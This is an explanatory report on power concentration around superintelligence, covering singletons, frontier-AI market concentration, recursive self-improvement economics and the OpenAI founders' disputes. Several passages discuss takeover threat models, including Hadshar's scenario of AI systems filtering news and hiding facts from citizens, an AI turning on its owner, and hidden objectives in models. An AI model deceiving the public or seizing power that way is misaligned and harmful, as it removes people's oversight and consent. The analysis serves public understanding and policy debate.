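# Who would control superintelligence: concentrated power and the movements against it

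## What does it mean to call superintelligence a hegemonic power?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it is possible and when it might arrive. Much of the writing about it concerns whether it would do what its makers wanted. Other writers assume that it would, and ask who would rule if a few people controlled it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose machines did the same work might not need their cooperation. People who call superintelligence a hegemonic power usually mean some version of this worry, but the phrase covers several claims, and one can accept some without accepting others.

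### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as skilled humans across most cognitive work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that people had expected machines of human-level intelligence since the 1940s, often in about twenty years, and that the expected date had slipped by a year every year. Forecasts have since become much shorter, and the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cited predictions of AGI in under five years.

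Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but writers disagree about how much more. Carvalho uses the word for AI models that exceed the capability of any human. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines it more strictly as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system slightly better than the best accountants, lawyers and programmers might meet Carvalho's definition but not Bostrom's, and it is much less obvious that such a system would let its owner dominate anyone.

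The United States government now uses "super intelligence" in its correspondence for AI that already exists, while the research literature still uses the word for something that far surpasses people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds only the executive branch, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

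Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few developers able to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, covers much the same systems under the name general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Compute is the hardware and running time that developers need to train and operate their models. It matters to the question of power because a warehouse of chips is much harder to copy than an algorithm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computation and data.

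An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that would follow if AI systems improved AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for it in 1965, in a passage Bostrom quotes. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He did not say who "us" was, so a machine docile towards one company's executives, or one head of state, would meet his condition as he worded it.

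### Two senses of hegemony

In international relations, a hegemon is a state that dominates its rivals and can largely set the rules they live under. American AI policy is often framed in similar terms. An earlier executive order, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At the White House ceremony in September 2026, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to the news agency IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

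The other sense comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who developed his ideas in prison notebooks after Mussolini's government jailed him in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why capitalist societies in the West had proved so hard to overturn. He thought that ruling groups relied partly on police and armies, but that they also led, by spreading a view of the world through schools, churches, newspapers and political parties. Once the ruled took that view for common sense, their rulers seldom needed to use force. Hegemony in this sense is rule that people accept because the alternatives no longer occur to them, or seem childish when they do. A belief is hegemonic if it helps keep a group in charge and nobody seriously debates it in public, and such a belief may still be true.

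A single AI company could have either kind of hegemony without the other. Suppose one firm's model is two years ahead of every other, and the firm keeps it for itself, using it to outbid competitors, break into their networks and anticipate regulators. The firm dominates because nobody can match it, even if the public detests it and legislators hold hearings. Now suppose another firm has five close competitors, any of which might overtake it within months. It dominates nobody, but ministers, journalists and the competitors themselves have adopted its view that AI of this kind is coming whatever anyone does and that only the people who build it are fit to govern it. That view would still shape what governments regard as possible even if the firm went bankrupt.

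The two can also arrive together. Rose Hadshar imagines such a case in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her story, the executives of two AI companies have enough power by 2035 to seize the council that runs American AI development. They do not need to, because their AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the news, and most citizens see little to worry about. This is a weak form of Gramsci's consent, since the same systems hide the facts people would need in order to withhold it.

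### Singletons, decisive leads and concentrated power

The upper limit of dominance is what Bostrom (2005) called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

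The definition leaves open who makes the decisions. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, or if a moral code spread until everyone found it in their interest to follow it, he would count the result as one agency. This comes close to hegemony in Gramsci's sense, though Gramsci would also have asked whose values they were originally.

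Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies. He also saw reasons to want a good one. It could end arms races, for example, which independent states may be unable to do. His main worry was that a singleton might turn bad. When a single state ruins its economy or its people, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its population can leave, and better ideas eventually arrive from outside. None of these checks would work under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

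Bostrom's later paper draws the most useful distinction for the question of who rules, between a singleton and the capture of the future by a small group. Many people could together shape a singleton's decisions, so one could oppose capture by a few and still want a singleton. One reason to want one is that biotechnology might one day make it cheap to engineer a destructive organism and ruinously expensive to defend against it. In a world of many independent actors, someone would then sooner or later release such an organism.

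A decisive strategic advantage is the lead that might create a singleton. Bostrom's 2014 book defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder could then turn this lead into a singleton. It could stop all rival AI programmes by threatening or taking military action, so that nobody ever caught up. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. If that is right, nobody can say in advance how large a lead in intelligence would be decisive.

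The atomic bomb gives some idea of how hard the definition is to meet. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one member suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace granted that the plan might have worked for the United States, but thought that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done the same for itself. The bomb belonged to a state made up of a great many people, and the fear about AI is that a small group might no longer need so many people's cooperation.

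Power concentration is a looser idea than either of Bostrom's. It means that a small group gains largely unchecked power over decisions that affect everyone else, which can happen without anyone conquering the world. Hadshar is concerned with the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. She notes that no institution does that today, not even the most powerful government, so seizing one government would not be nearly enough.

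### Wealth is not an army

Arguments about concentrated power often conflate different kinds of power. Wealth is a claim on resources. By Hadshar's count, the three richest men in the world own over $1 trillion between them, but that money doesn't give any of them the right to levy a tax. Market power is the ability to dictate terms to customers who cannot go elsewhere, and a company can be huge without having much of it. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, $680 billion or about 0.6% of world output, but many of its shoppers have another supermarket nearby. Carvalho fears that a few AI companies could have far more market power because their customers would have far fewer alternatives, and a firm or even a country that depended on their systems could suffer badly if they denied it access.

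Political power is the ability to make binding decisions or to block them. Trump's renaming order is a small example, in which one signature changed the vocabulary of every federal agency. Military power is the ability to coerce by force, and it sometimes requires few soldiers. Hadshar cites the 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

Having one kind of power can help an actor gain another, but it doesn't always. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. If it rose 10,000-fold, the team would have a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought such a firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by governments than to start taking the world's resources unpunished. His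 starting budget looks small now (Hadshar cites an estimate of $480 million for training a single model, Grok-4), but his point about confiscation does not depend on it. A rich company operates on the territory of a state that has an army. To avoid confiscation, the company would have to control the state's forces, defeat them, or make itself so useful that no government dared to act against it.

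### Who controls those who control the AI

Carvalho opens his essay with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt bargains with the US government, first for a lease on Ohio and eventually for supreme executive power. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers take to stand for AI, could equally stand for the economic and political elite that comes out of the AI revolution with new forms of power. Whether humans control the AI matters, he writes, but so does "who controls those who control the AI". He thinks fear of rogue machines has overshadowed this conflict, which he calls "Humans vs Humans".

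Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction between the "control problem", how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the "political problem", how to get the people and institutions whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving the control problem does not solve the political one, and could make it worse. Hadshar lists the risk that an AI system might turn on its owner as one reason why ambitious people might hold back from using it to seize power, and a perfectly obedient system would remove that deterrent.

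She also warns that the distinction is blurry, because in many scenarios humans and AI systems would both gain power at everyone else's expense. She finds it far from obvious which outcome would be much worse. Some precautions help with both risks, such as audits that look for hidden objectives in a model, whoever put them there. Others may reduce one risk but increase the other. Bostrom thought that publishing AI research openly would make it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits, but would also make the race closer and leave the leading developer less room to pause for safety work.

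Harm from AI already in use requires neither a rebellious machine nor a would-be dictator with superhuman help. Bostrom's examples include facial recognition and data mining that discriminate against disfavoured groups, invade people's privacy or help repressive governments find dissidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some risks of the most capable systems are already materialising, with documented harms, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. A facial recognition system that identifies the wrong man shows that institutions deploy AI carelessly and that the people affected have little say, but it is not evidence that a company could take over a state. Thinking a takeover absurd is also no reason to ignore such errors.

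### Two disputes

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning, though far from certain. Her case depends on AI replacing most human labour and on feedback loops putting one developer far ahead of the rest. AI might not replace that much labour, and the feedback loops might die out. Capabilities that matter for domination, such as persuasion, may also have low limits, and voters, courts and rival elites would fight to keep the power they have. Expert forecasts are only a loose guide, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked about the full automation of labour, they gave 2116. Christiano agreed that very fast gains in capability could produce a decisive advantage,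 especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The other dispute is about the effect of the predictions themselves. Critics of the AI companies hold that talk of superintelligence helps to concentrate power, because it presents a handful of firms as the custodians of a historic technology and so gives them a claim to money, public deference and access to presidents. Hadshar is not one of these critics, but she concedes part of their point. Publicising how a small group could seize power may give ideas to people who want to, and if everyone believes that everyone else is reaching for control, some will grab it first in self-defence. The obvious reply is that silence would leave the subject to those with the most to gain from it, who already know that powerful technology is worth having. But the critics' claim could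 hold even if superintelligence never arrives. A government that believes the race will have only one winner has a reason to merge its laboratories, waive its rules and pour resources into one or two favoured companies, and those companies would keep much of the resulting power.

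## How concentrated is frontier AI now, and could one developer pull away?

Frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, and which one leads depends on the measure. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Google owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else, and Anthropic now reports more revenue than OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. These companies compete with and supply one another, and some own shares in others. None leads at every layer of the business, which is a good reason to doubt that any could dominate the rest today. That could change if AI systems began to do most of the research that improves AI, because the first company to achieve this might leave the others behind.

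### Chips and data centres

Chip design is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), which relays estimates based on company accounts and chip sales. Nvidia has about 91% of the mentions projected for this year in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that researchers cite in open papers. Its share is probably higher there because Google has mostly kept its own chips, called TPUs, for its own data centres, so few outside researchers have used them. Google now sells some TPUs to other data-centre operators, and those sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to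 55% in Q3* (2026).

Nvidia designs its chips but relies mainly on TSMC to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors. Anyone hoping to monopolise AI through chips would therefore need TSMC's factories as well as Nvidia's designs.

Ownership of the finished chips is less lopsided, but it has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, so it depends on Nvidia much less than the others do. These figures are rough because Epoch adds different chips together by their peak arithmetic speed, which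 is an imperfect guide to how much useful work they do, and because its data do not cover every owner.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute rather than owning it, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier developers. The two companies have been expanding their use of compute faster than the world's supply has grown, which they cannot do forever. Epoch thinks they may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry adds capacity.

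### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 60% of the market adds 3,600 to the index, while three firms with 20% each add a total of 1,200.

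Good market-share data exist for cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives estimates by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share of cloud revenue (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
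| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 1,342 |

Smaller firms share the remaining 24%. If none of them has more than 2%, they add at most 48 points, so the index is between 1,342 and 1,390. A market of seven or eight equal firms would score about the same. In chip design, Nvidia's 60% share alone would give a higher score than a market of three equal firms.

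The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated over the past year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29%, 20% and 13% of it a year earlier. Their combined share fell only from 62% to 61%, but the sum of their squared shares fell from 1,410 to 1,293 because Amazon lost market share to Google. This score is only a rough guide to AI, because according to TelecomTV, AI services make up about a third of the cloud market, and the rest is ordinary business computing. The table also leaves out Meta, one of the five largest owners of AI compute, because it uses its chips mainly for itself.

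A more serious weakness is that the index counts every company as independent, when these companies are not. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together invested another $26 billion. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic were a single company, the cloud index would rise by 1,000 points, to 2,342. That figure would overstate how united they are, since Amazon and Google compete hard for cloud customers and neither controls Anthropic. But their stakes give both companies an interest in Anthropic's success, even though it is a rival.

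The index also doesn't measure how few people control each company. Even in a market with eight equal competitors, a few dozen people could make the decisions. At Anthropic, for example, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust.

### Revenue, customers and spending

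Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, up nearly 50%. Anthropic's figure is more reliable because the company published it in the prospectus for its share sale, where misstatements carry legal penalties, although auditors normally examine annual accounts rather than quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figure comes from a presentation to investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on an unnamed person for the figure, while Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* used documents that The Wall Street Journal had seen.

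The comparison is also skewed in Anthropic's favor, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Both companies also often quote a run rate, which projects recent business over a whole year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), and OpenAI told investors in September that its own was about $50 billion. Neither company has yet earned that much in a year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

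A year ago OpenAI was well ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue has almost tripled since then, which implies roughly $3.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic earned about that much in the entire second half of that year. The order could easily change again, because Anthropic's growth has slowed from 144% a quarter to 47% and OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win back business customers.

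ChatGPT has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, judging by OpenAI's statement to investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Anthropic depends on businesses. More than 11,900 customers paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September, including over half of the Fortune 500. That gives it a foothold in much of the American economy, but its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so it can hardly dictate terms to them.

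The largest spenders are mostly the companies that own the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their October forecasts of capital spending for the year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, although not all of it goes on AI. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend another $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Anthropic has promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure over the coming decades, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

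Such sums keep newcomers out, but they also strain the companies already in the market. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter, while Anthropic's was $567 million. The much larger losses in the headlines, such as the $80.7 billion for the first half of the year reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), mostly come from accounting charges on notes that investors can convert into shares. The companies spend so much partly because each is afraid of falling behind the others, whereas a secure monopolist would have little need to cut prices or spend cash at this rate.

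### How automated research could widen a lead

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both gain one point a month on some scale of ability. The leader's models are always six points better. Now suppose those models become good enough to do much of the work of AI research. They find ways to get more ability out of the same chips, so the next model is better and finds further improvements faster. If this quadruples the leader's pace, it will be 24 points ahead by the time the rival reaches the same stage, even though the rival is still only six months behind.

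The gap might still close, because the rival can go through the same acceleration and the leader may run into limits. It would become decisive only if the leader used its time ahead to make catching up impossible, by buying up the chips or turning its lead into political power. But even a short lead could be dangerous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in power over the world.

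Whether the pace would quadruple or barely change depends on the strength of the feedback, which their paper tries to estimate. It defines algorithmic efficiency by the computing needed to train a model to a given level: if a new method halves the computing, efficiency has doubled. Better models raise efficiency, and higher efficiency produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating if a developer hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. It could if this product is greater than 1:

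return to research effort × research effort gained from a more capable model × capability gained from more efficient algorithms

Below 1, progress slows down unless the developer adds people or chips. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and above 1 the rate itself keeps rising. Progress could slow down even with machines doing all the research, if each new idea was harder to find than the last. This contradicts I. J. Good, who thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The loop could also pass 1 while people were still doing part of the work.

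The paper sets the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. For the third term, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Raising the score by one point has typically required about 15% more computing, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research about 15% more productive. The extra research then improves algorithmic efficiency by about 15%, enough to raise the score another point and make research more productive again.

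The evidence so far suggests a gain of about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which averages about 9% a point. To average 15%, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is only one part of research, so the gain in research as a whole was probably smaller. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

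The 9% average offers only limited reassurance, because the models changed a great deal over the period it covers. The first few points may have been worth almost nothing and the latest ones much more. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures suggest a stronger loop, but the companies chose what to measure and publish, and neither figure shows how much faster research went as a result.

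A limited supply of chips is the most obvious thing that could hold it back. By one estimate in the paper, 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A model with many good ideas would still have to test them, and the tests would compete for the same chips. Some algorithmic improvements also help only at larger scale, so a developer with new methods but no new hardware might gain little from them.

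Another obstacle is that AI may speed up some parts of the work and not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the total would fall by half and then stop falling until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts for this reason. They also think AI is likely to improve first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems. A company's AI could leap ahead at those tasks and remain ordinary at running a business or persuading a legislature.

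A slower feedback loop also runs through revenue. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual AI companies already benefit from this loop, and Anthropic's growth fits this pattern. But investors can fund spending that a company's current revenue doesn't cover. OpenAI loses more than it earns and was still raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times.

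In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. By his account, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so one should not take the plan as a forecast. Still, a company that thought its lead was safe would be unlikely to write this way.

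### Oligopoly, and how one would notice a change

Frontier AI is currently a contested oligopoly. Very few companies can afford to compete, but OpenAI lost its lead in revenue within a year, and Amazon is losing cloud business to Google. Chip design is the closest to a monopoly, but even there Nvidia's largest customers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

Market shares would be a late sign that one developer was pulling away, since customers can only respond to a model after its release. They could also mislead, because a developer whose models had become very good at research might move chips from serving customers to its own research, and its revenue would then fall as its lead grew. A better warning would be a rise towards 15% in the research productivity gained per point of capability, especially if one developer reached that level well before the others. How long one developer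 stays at the top of a capabilities index would show whether its rivals could still catch up.

All of these measures leave out models that developers withhold from the public, because outsiders cannot see them. Such a model earns no revenue and need not appear on any index, but it can still do research for its owner. Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running their own AI. They found no public data on how much developers spend running their own AI for research, which is where a runaway lead would probably show first.

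## What rival plans exist for who should control superintelligence?

People who expect superintelligence disagree about who should control it. Some want the American government to build it first. Others would entrust it to an alliance of democracies, to several great powers that hold one another in check, or to an international body. The heads of Meta and OpenAI promise it to everybody. Most of these plans are driven by a fear that somebody worse will build it first. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared this about Google. Within two years, their colleagues had the same fear about Musk.

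### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

In May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

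A month later Altman proposed to use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. In the same email he suggested that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The technology would be used for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

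OpenAI's founders worried most about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for that description, but acted on it by telling his colleague Greg Brockman to raise OpenAI's pay offers. A month earlier, Musk had already agreed with another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI. Sutskever argued that the "open" in its name meant only that everyone should enjoy the results.

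By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would require computing worth billions of dollars, which a charity could hardly raise. OpenAI (2024) published their correspondence from that year in a post arguing its side of the lawsuit. In July, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, add a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually become a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date.

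The founders then had to settle who would control the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to own more than half of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected this to change quickly, and he sketched a board of up to 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told him they could not accept the arrangement. They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said they feared one too. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

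In the same email, they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. OpenAI reproduces this passage but does not discuss it in its own account, whereas Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* leads with it. Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. He left in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

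Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by turning it towards profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not consider whether the founders had broken promises to Musk or misused his donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk called the dismissal a technicality and vowed to appeal, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports.

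Altman repeated the 2017 argument on the witness stand, testifying that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. But that fear did not reduce the number of people trying to build AGI. Fear of DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and the quarrel over OpenAI ended with Musk starting his own company.

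### The case for a few careful holders

The argument for leaving superintelligence to a few holders is nevertheless serious. Advanced AI will have dangerous capabilities, and they will spread to anyone who wants them unless somebody restricts access. Developers who race one another take fewer precautions, so it is safer to have few of them. And careful developers need to stay ahead because someone less scrupulous may win.

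Terrorism is the clearest example of the danger from spreading AI capabilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that capable AI could help small groups make biological weapons or disable power grids. They argue that defenders of such infrastructure must find and repair every weakness because an attacker needs only one. The evidence is strongest for hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the cyber risks of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model undeniable, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow".

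This is a good reason to keep some AI systems away from terrorists. It is a much weaker reason to give them to one company or one government, because dozens of responsible governments could hold a system that no terrorist could obtain. A small group might also be unable to keep the technology to itself. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival state might steal the model. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which would require only a customer's access.

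The claim that races reduce caution is better supported. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level it knows how to control. Tests can show that it is approaching that level, but the results are useless if competition prevents it from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

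Supporters of rapid development reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that these models may do some of the research themselves, so slower progress would delay safety work too. That may be true of technical work, but better models do not make legislatures deliberate faster or hostile governments trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of over 10% of losing control of the technology if the alternative was losing to a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test was willing to accept a risk of three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

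Self-interest can lead countries to race even when racing is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the problem as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 units of benefit. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The two philosophers lower the benefit of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, but racing is still each country's best choice, since 1 is more than 0. That would change only if a mutual race were worse for a country than letting the other race alone, as it would be if it were likely to kill everyone. Otherwise, their case against racing depends on their other claim, that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

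The remaining step, that a less scrupulous rival may win, assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI but not a system only slightly behind it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories have to produce. An intelligence explosion could open a large enough gap, but the rival would have strong reason to close it by theft or sabotage. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Even if he is right, a three-year lead is very long in an industry where OpenAI lost first place in revenue within a year.

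The argument also assumes that the rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, although they noted that politicians increasingly talked as if it were. A country that starts racing because it expects a race may cause one. Somebody also has to judge who is scrupulous, and the OpenAI emails give reason for caution. Almost everyone in them distrusted someone else's ambitions, but only Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had been careless about the dangers of their own project.

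The argument therefore justifies restricting the most dangerous systems and finding some way to end a race. It does not establish who should control superintelligence, and the plans below all differ on that.

### A national project

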